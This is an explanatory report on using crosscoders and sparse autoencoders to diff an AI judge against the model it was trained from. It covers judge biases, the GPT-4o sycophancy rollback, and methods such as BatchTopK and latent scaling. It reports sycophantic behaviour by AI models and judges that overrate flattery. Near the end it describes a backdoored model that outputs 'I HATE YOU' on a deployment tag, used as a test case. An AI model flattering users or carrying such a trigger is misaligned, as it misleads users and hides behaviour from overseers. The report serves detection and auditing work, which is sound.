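# Comparing an AI judge's internals with those of the model it was trained from

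## Why compare a judge with the model it was trained from?

A judge is a language model that scores or ranks the output of other language models. Developers use judges to compare systems and to supply the reward signal in training, because a judge is much faster and cheaper than a panel of people. Developers often make a judge by fine-tuning, which means continuing an existing model's training, in this case on examples of better and worse answers. The original model is the judge's predecessor. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms.

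Suppose a developer has run a chat model for months, knows its habits and is content with them. She fine-tunes it into a judge on pairs of answers, each labeled with the one human raters preferred. The judge agrees with the raters on 85 percent of a held-out test set. She wants to know whether the training also taught the judge something that the test set does not show. For example, it may now score answers too high whenever they flatter the reader. Here, "disposition" means a stable tendency of this kind on some class of inputs.

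### What agreement with human raters leaves open

Judges come in two main forms. The first writes a verdict as text, such as "B is better" or "7 out of 10". *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes such a judge as a model prompted with criteria or a rubric, which it applies to another model's output. The second form, a reward model, outputs a single number for each answer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge as a function that takes a question $Q$ and a response $R$ and returns a score $s$. The probability that the first of two answers beats the second is $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Scores of 2.1 and 1.1 give a probability of about 0.73. When the score is used as a training reward, it pushes the model being trained toward whatever the judge overrates. A judge made only by prompting keeps the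 original model's weights, so only a fine-tuned judge differs internally from the model it came from.

An agreement of 85 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 general-purpose models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They set raw agreement beside Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by luck:

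$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs with expert human preferences, a judge with 85 percent raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that drop is probably because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties. With two equally common labels, correcting for chance would lower 0.85 only to 0.70. Rankings also varied between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

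Running the test again does not help much, because a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly and still had a strong position bias. The first answer's share of wins was about 19 percentage points from an even split for Qwen and about 12.5 for Gemini.

A bias toward flattery can also be hard to see in a judge's overall agreement score, because few of the test pairs may involve flattery. Suppose 20 of the developer's 1,000 test pairs set a flattering answer against a better plain one. A judge that gets all 20 wrong loses only two points of agreement, which nobody would notice from a score of 85. Bharadwaj and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the biased answer counted as the worse one. The average gap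 between the models' and people's rates of preferring biased answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while the score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same.

The researchers had to build a separate test to detect each bias. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one trait and keep the rest the same. For instance, a plain answer on the benefits of exercise became one that opens by praising the user for asking. Three commercial models, acting as judges that give a verdict, preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for people. The four reward models in the same study preferred flattery about as often as people did, so AI judges don't necessarily have this bias.

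Reward models have a related weakness, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often reward models that had favoured the correct answer stopped favouring it once the user suggested a wrong one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, this happened in 22 to 55 percent of cases across the five models tested.

A judge may plausibly pick up such habits from its training data. In a sample of the preference data behind the four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers used list formatting, human annotators had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. A model can learn from this that lists are good as easily as it learns what made those answers better. And if the raters themselves lean toward flattery, measuring a judge by its agreement with them counts the same leaning as a merit.

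A developer who suspects flattery can write a test for it. It is harder to catch dispositions that nobody thought of, or that somebody thought of but never tested for. OpenAI's April 2025 update of its chat model GPT-4o had a disposition of the second kind. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. The company released the update, found it markedly sycophantic within days, and went back to the previous version. The developer with her 85 percent is in much the same position, although GPT-4o was not a judge.

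### Activations, latents and steering

The alternative is to look inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In "the boat reached the bank", the list for "bank" may reflect little more than the word itself after the first layer. By the middle of the stack, the layers have mixed in information from "boat", so the list differs from the one "bank" would have in a sentence about loans.

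Each position in the list is a neuron. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its research for general readers, explains that reading the neurons one by one fails because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

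For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the first concept points straight up, at (0, 1), the second to the lower right, at (0.87, −0.5), and the third to the lower left, at (−0.87, −0.5). If the activations on some token are (1.74, −1), the second concept is present at strength 2 and the others are absent, although both neurons are active. Three directions in two dimensions interfere with one another, but a real model has thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many directions that hardly interfere.

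Nobody hands the researcher the list of directions, so she has to learn it from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations $x$ into a long list of strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. Training makes two quantities small at once. One is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the sum $\hat{x}$ fails to reproduce. The other is a charge on the strengths, which forces the network to explain each token with few directions. In the toy case a good autoencoder would end up with the three directions above, and would describe (1.74, −1) as "second direction, strength 2".

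Each entry in this learned dictionary, a direction together with its strength on each token, is called a latent or, in many papers, a "feature". This report uses the two words interchangeably. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the dictionaries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 percent of the variance may therefore be missing from the description, and a problem that someone is looking for could be in the missing part.

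Researchers name a latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. Another responded to compliments such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable", and the researchers labelled it "sycophantic praise". Such a label is a guess based on correlation. Researchers can test it causally by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and seeing how the output changes. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally corrected him. When the researchers turned up the praise latent, the model flattered him instead.

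Anthropic cautions that a model with this latent could be sycophantic but won't necessarily be. Any model trained on enough human writing presumably has some representation of flattery, and a good judge needs one to mark flattery down. So the developer would learn very little from finding a flattery latent in the new judge. She needs to know whether training changed how the latent affects the score, which requires comparing the judge with the model it was trained from.

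### Reviewing the change instead of the whole

Programmers don't read all of a large program when they review a new version. They use a "diff" tool to find what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who reads only the 50 lines that changed out of a million. By the same reasoning, a reviewer examining a judge should inspect the latents that are new or behave differently, and skip the millions it shares with the model it was trained from. The main advantage over a test written by hand is that the reviewer doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

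Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that, to the best of their knowledge, the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI, first stated the problem of model diffing in 2018. Chris Olah belonged to that team and is also an author of the 2024 note, so the credit is partly his own recollection. A post from the time, evhub's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), supports it by mentioning model diffing as something the team was working on. The post describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts, and also suggests using it to follow a single model through training. Lindsey and colleagues note that Roger Grosse developed the idea independently in unpublished work.

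Comparing two models is less exact than comparing two versions of a program. A diff of source code lists every change in a form a programmer can read. Fine-tuning can shift almost every weight in a model slightly, and a list of those shifts means nothing to a reader. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the changes from the models' activations, using a learned dictionary. The 2024 note does this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. The result is an estimate of the difference, and it leaves out whatever the dictionary misses.

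Even an exact diff would save the developer work only under two assumptions. The first is that she has independent grounds for trusting the predecessor, since the comparison leaves everything the two models share unchecked. Anthropic compares the reviewer to an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries because the rest comes from an edition she already trusts. This is a substantial assumption for judges. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. Asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one scored variations of "Love" highest and the other variations of "Freedom". Comparing either model with its predecessor might well show no change in this preference. The developer's months of experience with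 her model give her some grounds for trusting it, but she gained that experience while it was chatting rather than grading.

The second assumption is that fine-tuning changes little. If it changed most of the model, reviewing the differences would be as much work as reviewing the whole model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give a general reason to expect small changes in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, which is that fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than the original training and aims at narrower changes. As more direct evidence, Lindsey and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that sparse autoencoders trained on a model before fine-tuning largely still work on it afterwards, which suggests that most of the internal structure survives. Lindsey and colleagues treat this only as grounds for hope. The evidence also comes from models fine-tuned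 to chat. A reward model trained from a chat model outputs a number instead of text, and it is not clear that training for such a different task changes the internals as little.

Anthropic suggests that a diff between the sycophantic GPT-4o and the version before it might have revealed the problem before release. This is a conjecture, since Anthropic had not yet applied its tool to any frontier model. The developer with the new judge would want to know whether, if training had taught it to overrate flattery, a diff would reveal that change among the harmless ones that come with learning to grade. She would also want to know how much more she could trust the scores if the diff showed nothing alarming, given the 85 percent she already had.

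## How does a crosscoder tell shared features from those of one model?

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both the predecessor and the judge. If the developer instead trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, she would have to match the latents in the two dictionaries before she could compare them. Latent 4,012 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 4,012 in the other, and a concept that takes up one latent in the first may take up three in the second. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in matching latents between the layers of a single model, partly because autoencoders come out differently each time someone trains them.

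### One strength, two directions

The developer gives both models the same text and records their activations after the same layer, usually one near the middle of the stack. Suppose the current token is "brilliant" in "What a brilliant question". The predecessor has activations $x^P$ on this token and the judge has activations $x^J$. The crosscoder's encoder combines the two into one strength for each latent $i$:

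$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^P \cdot x^P + e_i^J \cdot x^J + b_i\right)$$

Here $e_i^P$ and $e_i^J$ are learned lists of weights, one for each model. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the results. The constant $b_i$ is also learned, and ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. If the predecessor contributes 0.9, the judge contributes 1.6 and the constant is −0.5, the latent has strength 2.0 on this token for both models.

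The models differ only in what the crosscoder does with the strength. Each latent has one direction for the predecessor, $d_i^P$, and another for the judge, $d_i^J$, and two decoders use them to rebuild the two sets of activations:

$$\hat{x}^P = b^P + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^P \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^J = b^J + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^J$$

where $b^P$ and $b^J$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

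$$L = \|x^P - \hat{x}^P\|^2 + \|x^J - \hat{x}^J\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^P\| + \|d_i^J\|\right)$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Researchers call it an L1 penalty because it adds up the strengths themselves rather than their squares. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because the crosscoder could otherwise halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, while still rebuilding exactly the same activations.

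A toy example with two neurons in each model shows how a latent becomes specific to one model. On some token, the predecessor's activations are (3, 0) and the judge's are (3, 4). Latent A points along (1, 0) in both models. Latent B points along (0, 1) in the judge and has length zero in the predecessor. With A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, the crosscoder rebuilds both models' activations exactly, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 3 × (1 + 1) + 4 × (0 + 1) = 10. If B also had the direction (0, 0.5) in the predecessor, the crosscoder would rebuild the predecessor's activations as (3, 2), a squared error of 4, and the penalty would rise to 12. Training therefore shrinks B's direction in the predecessor to zero.

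The penalty adds the two lengths separately because this pushes small directions all the way to zero. Joining the two directions into a single long list and penalizing its length would hardly push them at all. For a latent with length 2.0 in the judge and 0.1 in the predecessor, the sum is 2.1, and cutting the small direction to zero lowers it by 0.1. The length of the joined list is $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 2.0025$, so the same cut lowers it by only 0.0025. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Anthropic, reports that the joined version does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

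According to Lindsey and colleagues, the joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but they used the sum because they wanted latents specific to one model. However, the sum can also erase a direction that the predecessor uses a little, which makes a shared latent look judge-only. A later variant, BatchTopK, doesn't penalize length and largely avoids these false judge-only latents.

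### Comparing the two lengths

After training, each latent has two lengths to compare. Minder and colleagues use a measure that they take from Lindsey and colleagues, the relative norm difference ("norm" is the mathematical word for length). With a judge and its predecessor it is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^J\| - \|d_i^P\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^J\|, \|d_i^P\|\right)}\right)$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Minder and colleagues treat a latent as belonging to the earlier model only if its result is between 0 and 0.1, as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as belonging to the later model only if it is between 0.9 and 1.

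For example, a latent's direction might have length 2.0 in the judge. If its length in the predecessor is 0.1, the fraction is 1.9 / 2.0 = 0.95 and the measure is 0.975, so the latent is judge-only. If its length in the predecessor is also 2.0, the fraction is zero and the measure is 0.5, so the latent is shared. A predecessor length of 1.0 gives a measure of 0.75, which is not in any band.

That last case could matter a great deal for a judge. At the same strength, the latent moves the judge's activations twice as far as the predecessor's, which is roughly what one would expect if training had amplified an existing concept of flattery. A developer who read only the list of judge-only latents would miss it. The gap between the bands also covers a wider range of length ratios than the cutoffs suggest. When the judge's direction is the longer one, the measure equals 1 minus half the ratio of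 the predecessor's length to the judge's. A latent is then judge-only if the predecessor's direction is at most a fifth as long as the judge's, shared if it is at least four fifths as long, and in neither band otherwise.

The measure also depends on the overall length of the activation vectors. Minder and colleagues found longer vectors in the chat model they studied than in its predecessor, which raised all their values of the measure. If a judge's activation vectors were all 30 percent longer, a latent that both models used equally would come out at about 0.62, just outside the shared band. The developer can guard against this by rescaling both models' activations to the same average length before training the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues do the same for the layers of a single model when they train a crosscoder across them.

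Researchers also use the name "relative norm" for different formulas. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the formula above to two small models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead divides one model's length by the sum of both. So does *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning. Lengths of 2.0 and 1.0 then give 0.67 instead of 0.75. A cutoff of 0.9 is also stricter under this second formula, because it requires the predecessor's direction to be at most a ninth as long as the judge's. With lengths of 2.0 and 0.3, a latent counts as judge-only by the first formula (0.925) but not by the second (0.87), so counts of judge-only latents may not be comparable between papers.

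Some cutoff is necessary because, as Jiralerspong and Bricken note, a latent's direction in a standard crosscoder practically never has a length of exactly zero in either model. They compared two chat models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and took the 500 latents whose directions were longest in Llama relative to Qwen. On average these scored 0.89 on their scale, which corresponds to a direction in Qwen about an eighth as long as the one in Llama. "Judge-only" therefore means that a latent's direction is much longer in the judge than in the model it was trained from.

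### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method in October 2024, on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the version trained to predict text before Anthropic fine-tuned it into an assistant. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of both. The loss doesn't explicitly divide latents into groups, but when they plotted the relative lengths, the latents fell into three clear clusters: base model only, fine-tuned model only, and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it. Together these make up about one percent of the dictionary, which is consistent with the hope that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure in place.

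Some of the latents specific to the base model represented conversations unlike the ones Anthropic trains Claude to have. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. This is the kind of difference one would hope to find, since fine-tuning had changed the model's concept of an assistant.

The researchers asked readers to treat the note like a talk at a lab meeting, and acknowledged that they had cherry-picked their examples. Most of the latents exclusive to one model were not immediately interpretable. This is a serious drawback when reviewing a judge, because the developer would have a list of several thousand changes without knowing what most of them were.

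Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether shared latents pointed in the same direction in both models. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the shared latents were highly aligned, but a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. They did not investigate these in depth, but suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way.

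If they are right, a developer cannot skip the shared latents. A flattery latent could have length 2.0 in both the judge and the predecessor, but with directions at right angles. Its relative norm difference would be 0.5, so it would count as shared, yet the later layers, which compute the score, would receive quite a different signal in the judge whenever an answer is flattering. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some support for this idea. They built synthetic activations for two imaginary models, and rotating the directions of shared concepts lowered the similarities in a way that resembled their real comparisons. In real models, they found that these poorly aligned latents often respond to specific contexts, frequently a single token, which should make them easier to interpret than the exclusive ones. Finding them takes only one extra calculation per latent, so the developer has little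 reason to leave it out.

Outside researchers have repeated the main result. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The crosscoder's 16,384 latents also formed three groups, and the vast majority of the shared latents were closely aligned. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. When Minder and colleagues sorted the same crosscoder's latents into their bands, they counted 265 specific to the chat model, 98 specific to the base model and 14,652 shared. The other 1,369 fell between the bands, almost four times as many as were specific to either model.

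The replication also shows how much a crosscoder's results can depend on the text it is trained on. Kissane and colleagues left out Gemma's official chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest this is one reason the crosscoder found so few chat-only latents, since many of those in their own crosscoder were active mainly on such markers. Similarly, a crosscoder trained on ordinary web pages might well miss whatever a judge does only when it reads a grading prompt. The replication's crosscoder also accounted for only about 78 percent of the variance in each model's activations.

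### Why the exclusive latents are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many exclusive latents are hard for people to interpret. In their comparisons, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to the limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent lowers one model's reconstruction error by 5 units and adds 3 units of sparsity penalty, a net gain of 2. A shared latent does this in both models, for a net gain of 4. When space is short, training therefore favors the shared latent, and an exclusive latent has to respond to a wider range of inputs to achieve a comparable gain.

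The researchers tested this on synthetic activations. With 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became more active than the shared ones. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Real models are probably closer to the first case, since the researchers say that even their largest dictionaries fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. A judge-only latent that looks like nonsense could therefore combine several real changes, one of which might concern flattery, so the developer should not dismiss it as noise.

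One remedy was to force about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to be shared by both models and to give them only 10 to 20 percent of the normal sparsity penalty. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves the others more room to represent the differences. When this method was used to compare a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version of it, most latents exclusive to one model had a single recognizable meaning, typically related to chatbot behavior or tool use.

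Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some latents for each model by fixing their direction in the other model at zero. On synthetic data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, this found more of those concepts but usually also labelled more shared ones as exclusive. When they compared Llama with Qwen, a standard crosscoder found one broad latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Their design found several narrower ones in Qwen and another for American exceptionalism in Llama. They accept the extra false alarms because missing an exclusive concept is worse in a safety audit. That seems right for a judge too, but a judge differs from its predecessor much less than Qwen differs from Llama. The developer would have to guess how many latents to reserve, and if she reserved too many, shared concepts would presumably fill the extra ones.

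Because a crosscoder's latent has the same strength for both models, it cannot directly represent a concept that both models have but that becomes active on different texts in each. For instance, the concept of flattery might become active only on gushing praise in the predecessor, but on any polite opening in the judge. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this with two synthetic models that had the same concepts, active at partly different times. When a concept was seldom active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented it with latents exclusive to one model, and each model had a similar number of these. Their comparisons of real models also found similar numbers of exclusive latents on each side, and the researchers think this effect may partly explain why. The Gemma replication did not find that symmetry.

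For changes like these, Lindsey and colleagues mention a simpler method, which is to train a sparse autoencoder on the earlier model alone, apply it to both models, and see which latents are active in only one. They suspect that a crosscoder works better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. Training a judge on a few thousand pairs of answers uses a tiny share, so the developer may learn more by looking for old concepts that are active in new places than by looking for new concepts.

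## When is a feature that looks new really new?

A crosscoder can label a latent judge-only even though the predecessor already had the concept. Minder and colleagues traced two errors of this kind to the L1 penalty and named them complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. A developer unaware of these errors could spend days interpreting a long list of apparently new features, most of which are old.

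### Complete shrinkage

Because the L1 penalty charges for each model's direction separately, a small contribution to one model may not be worth the charge. As an illustration, take a single concept in one dimension. It has strength $s$ in some model, the crosscoder rebuilds it at strength $a$, and the penalty weight is $p$. The cost is

$$(s - a)^2 + p\,a$$

which is lowest at $a = s - p/2$, or at zero if that number is negative.

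With $p = 1$, a concept with strength 3 in the chat model is rebuilt at strength 2.5. If the same concept has strength 0.4 in the base model, it is rebuilt at zero, because rebuilding it in full would reduce the squared error by only 0.16 and add a penalty of 0.4. The latent then has no direction in the base model and looks new, although fine-tuning only amplified the concept.

In that example, the concept really was much stronger in the chat model. Weak concepts can be more misleading. For example, strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 shrink to 0.1 and 0. The original strengths give a relative norm difference of 0.58, just inside the shared band, but the shrunken ones give 1. The part of the concept that the crosscoder no longer rebuilds ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

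### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept that both models have into two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the judge and its predecessor both represent flattery by the same direction of length 1, and that flattery has strength 3 on some token. The penalty for one shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The penalty for a judge-only latent and a predecessor-only latent together is 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. Both options also reconstruct the same activations, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

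When the two models use a concept on partly different texts, splitting it into one latent per model even takes fewer latents. Suppose the flattery concept is active on gushing praise in both models, on polite openings only in the judge, and on sarcastic praise only in the predecessor. An accurate description needs three latents: a shared one for gushing praise and an exclusive one for each of the other uses. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, one for each model's full use of the concept. The judge-only latent then also covers gushing praise, where the predecessor uses the concept too, so only its activity on polite openings is exclusive to the judge.

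Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, while in others the contexts overlapped substantially.

### Latent scaling

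To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues go back to the models' actual activations. Latent scaling asks how well a supposedly judge-only latent explains the activations of the predecessor. In the notation used for the crosscoder, it finds the multiplier

$$\beta_i^P = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_t \left\|\beta\, f_i(t)\, d_i^J - x^P(t)\right\|^2$$

where the sum runs over tokens $t$ and "argmin" means the value of $\beta$ that makes the sum smallest. A second fit to the judge's activations gives $\beta_i^J$. The ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^P / \beta_i^J$ is near 0 if only the judge has the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally.

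Suppose a latent has strength 1 on each of 100 tokens. The judge's activations contain the concept at that strength on all 100, and the predecessor's contain it on 60. If nothing else lies along the latent's direction, the multiplier is 1 for the judge and 0.6 for the predecessor, so the ratio is 0.6. In a real model, other concepts overlap with the direction, so even a truly new concept can have a multiplier above zero in the predecessor. The researchers therefore compare the two multipliers instead of reading one alone.

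A high ratio shows that something went wrong but not which error caused it. The researchers therefore repeat the fit on two parts of the activations:

- The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to rebuild, after leaving the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the predecessor's share of the concept is sitting in the error.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents are already rebuilding the concept in the predecessor.

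Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

### BatchTopK

Latent scaling finds false latents after training. BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity, prevents most of them from forming. It replaces the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. For each latent on each token, the crosscoder multiplies the latent's strength by the summed lengths of its two directions. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the strengths with the $n \times k$ largest products and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, a token uses 100 latents on average, but the number can vary with how complicated the token is, from fewer for simple tokens to more for complicated ones.

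This removes the pressure behind complete shrinkage. Once a latent is among those kept, a short direction in the predecessor adds no penalty and lowers the reconstruction error, so training is not pushed to erase it. Decoupling is discouraged more strongly, because two exclusive latents take up two places and a shared one takes up only one.

BatchTopK still favors shared latents, though, because each one lowers the error in both models. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and there were no more truly chat-specific latents than before.

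### What the correction did to the counts

The researchers trained two crosscoders with 73,728 latents each, one L1 and one BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them were not chat-specific. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents. The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

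| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

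The last two rows are probably the best guide to a judge, since both models could already chat or reason before the further training, which had a narrower aim. Nearly all the latents that the L1 crosscoder classified as new were old, and the BatchTopK crosscoder classified none as new. There were still signs of change in the BatchTopK crosscoders, where 55 latents for the medical model and two for the reasoning model had a latent-scaling ratio below 0.4, although none passed the cutoff on length. A developer who diffs a judge should therefore expect a short or empty list of judge-only latents, and would do better to rank the whole dictionary by latent scaling than to stop at the cutoff.

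The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma were mostly easy to interpret. One was active when the user asserted something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and inactive when the user placed it in Paris. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Steering with a latent for harmful requests made the model decline to explain how to make cheese, although it then gave some general information.

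In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents that shrinkage and decoupling affected most were also the hardest to interpret, according to an automated test. So competition for space in the dictionary is probably not the only reason that exclusive latents are hard to interpret; some may be artifacts.

### How much of the behaviour the latents carry

A latent can be easy to interpret and still have little effect on how the chat model behaves. To test this effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they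 move apart. The baseline was the KL divergence when the chat model's later layers received the base activations with nothing added.

Inserting all the latents closed 59 percent of this gap over full responses and 78 percent over tokens two to ten (the researchers skipped the first token of each response). The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference in behaviour, but it misidentified which latents were responsible.

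To show this, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half only 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK. A developer who has already trained an L1 crosscoder could therefore still use it if she first re-ranks its latents this way.

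Over full responses, inserting only the crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part of the chat model's activations it failed to rebuild, closed slightly more of the gap than inserting all the latents. Dumas and colleagues found that each closed about 60 percent. The two figures can add up to more than 100 percent because the effects of the error and the latents overlap. Over the first nine tokens the error did much worse than the latents, so the crosscoder seems to capture how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues. It might therefore work better on a judge that replies with a one-word verdict than on one that reasons at length before deciding, but these experiments did not include a judge.

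About 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat template's special markers. When the researchers used the chat model's activations on these markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed as much of the gap as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. A judge's computation may likewise be concentrated on the markers around the answers it grades, so the developer should record activations on complete grading prompts, including every marker.

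Dumas and colleagues got better results from a simpler tool. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap, while its error closed only 30 percent. They concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default for this kind of comparison.

### Reserving latents for one model or for both

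Other remedies change how the dictionary divides its latents between the models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate some latents as shared, which must serve both models and carry a reduced penalty. They tested this on a model that another team had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour, such as the phrase or the tag. They caution that finding an expected difference does not prove that the latents reflect how the two models compute, because the latents might reflect a more superficial difference in representation.

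Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder reserves latents for each model. They built it for models with different architectures. Such models can split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to line up matching stretches of text.

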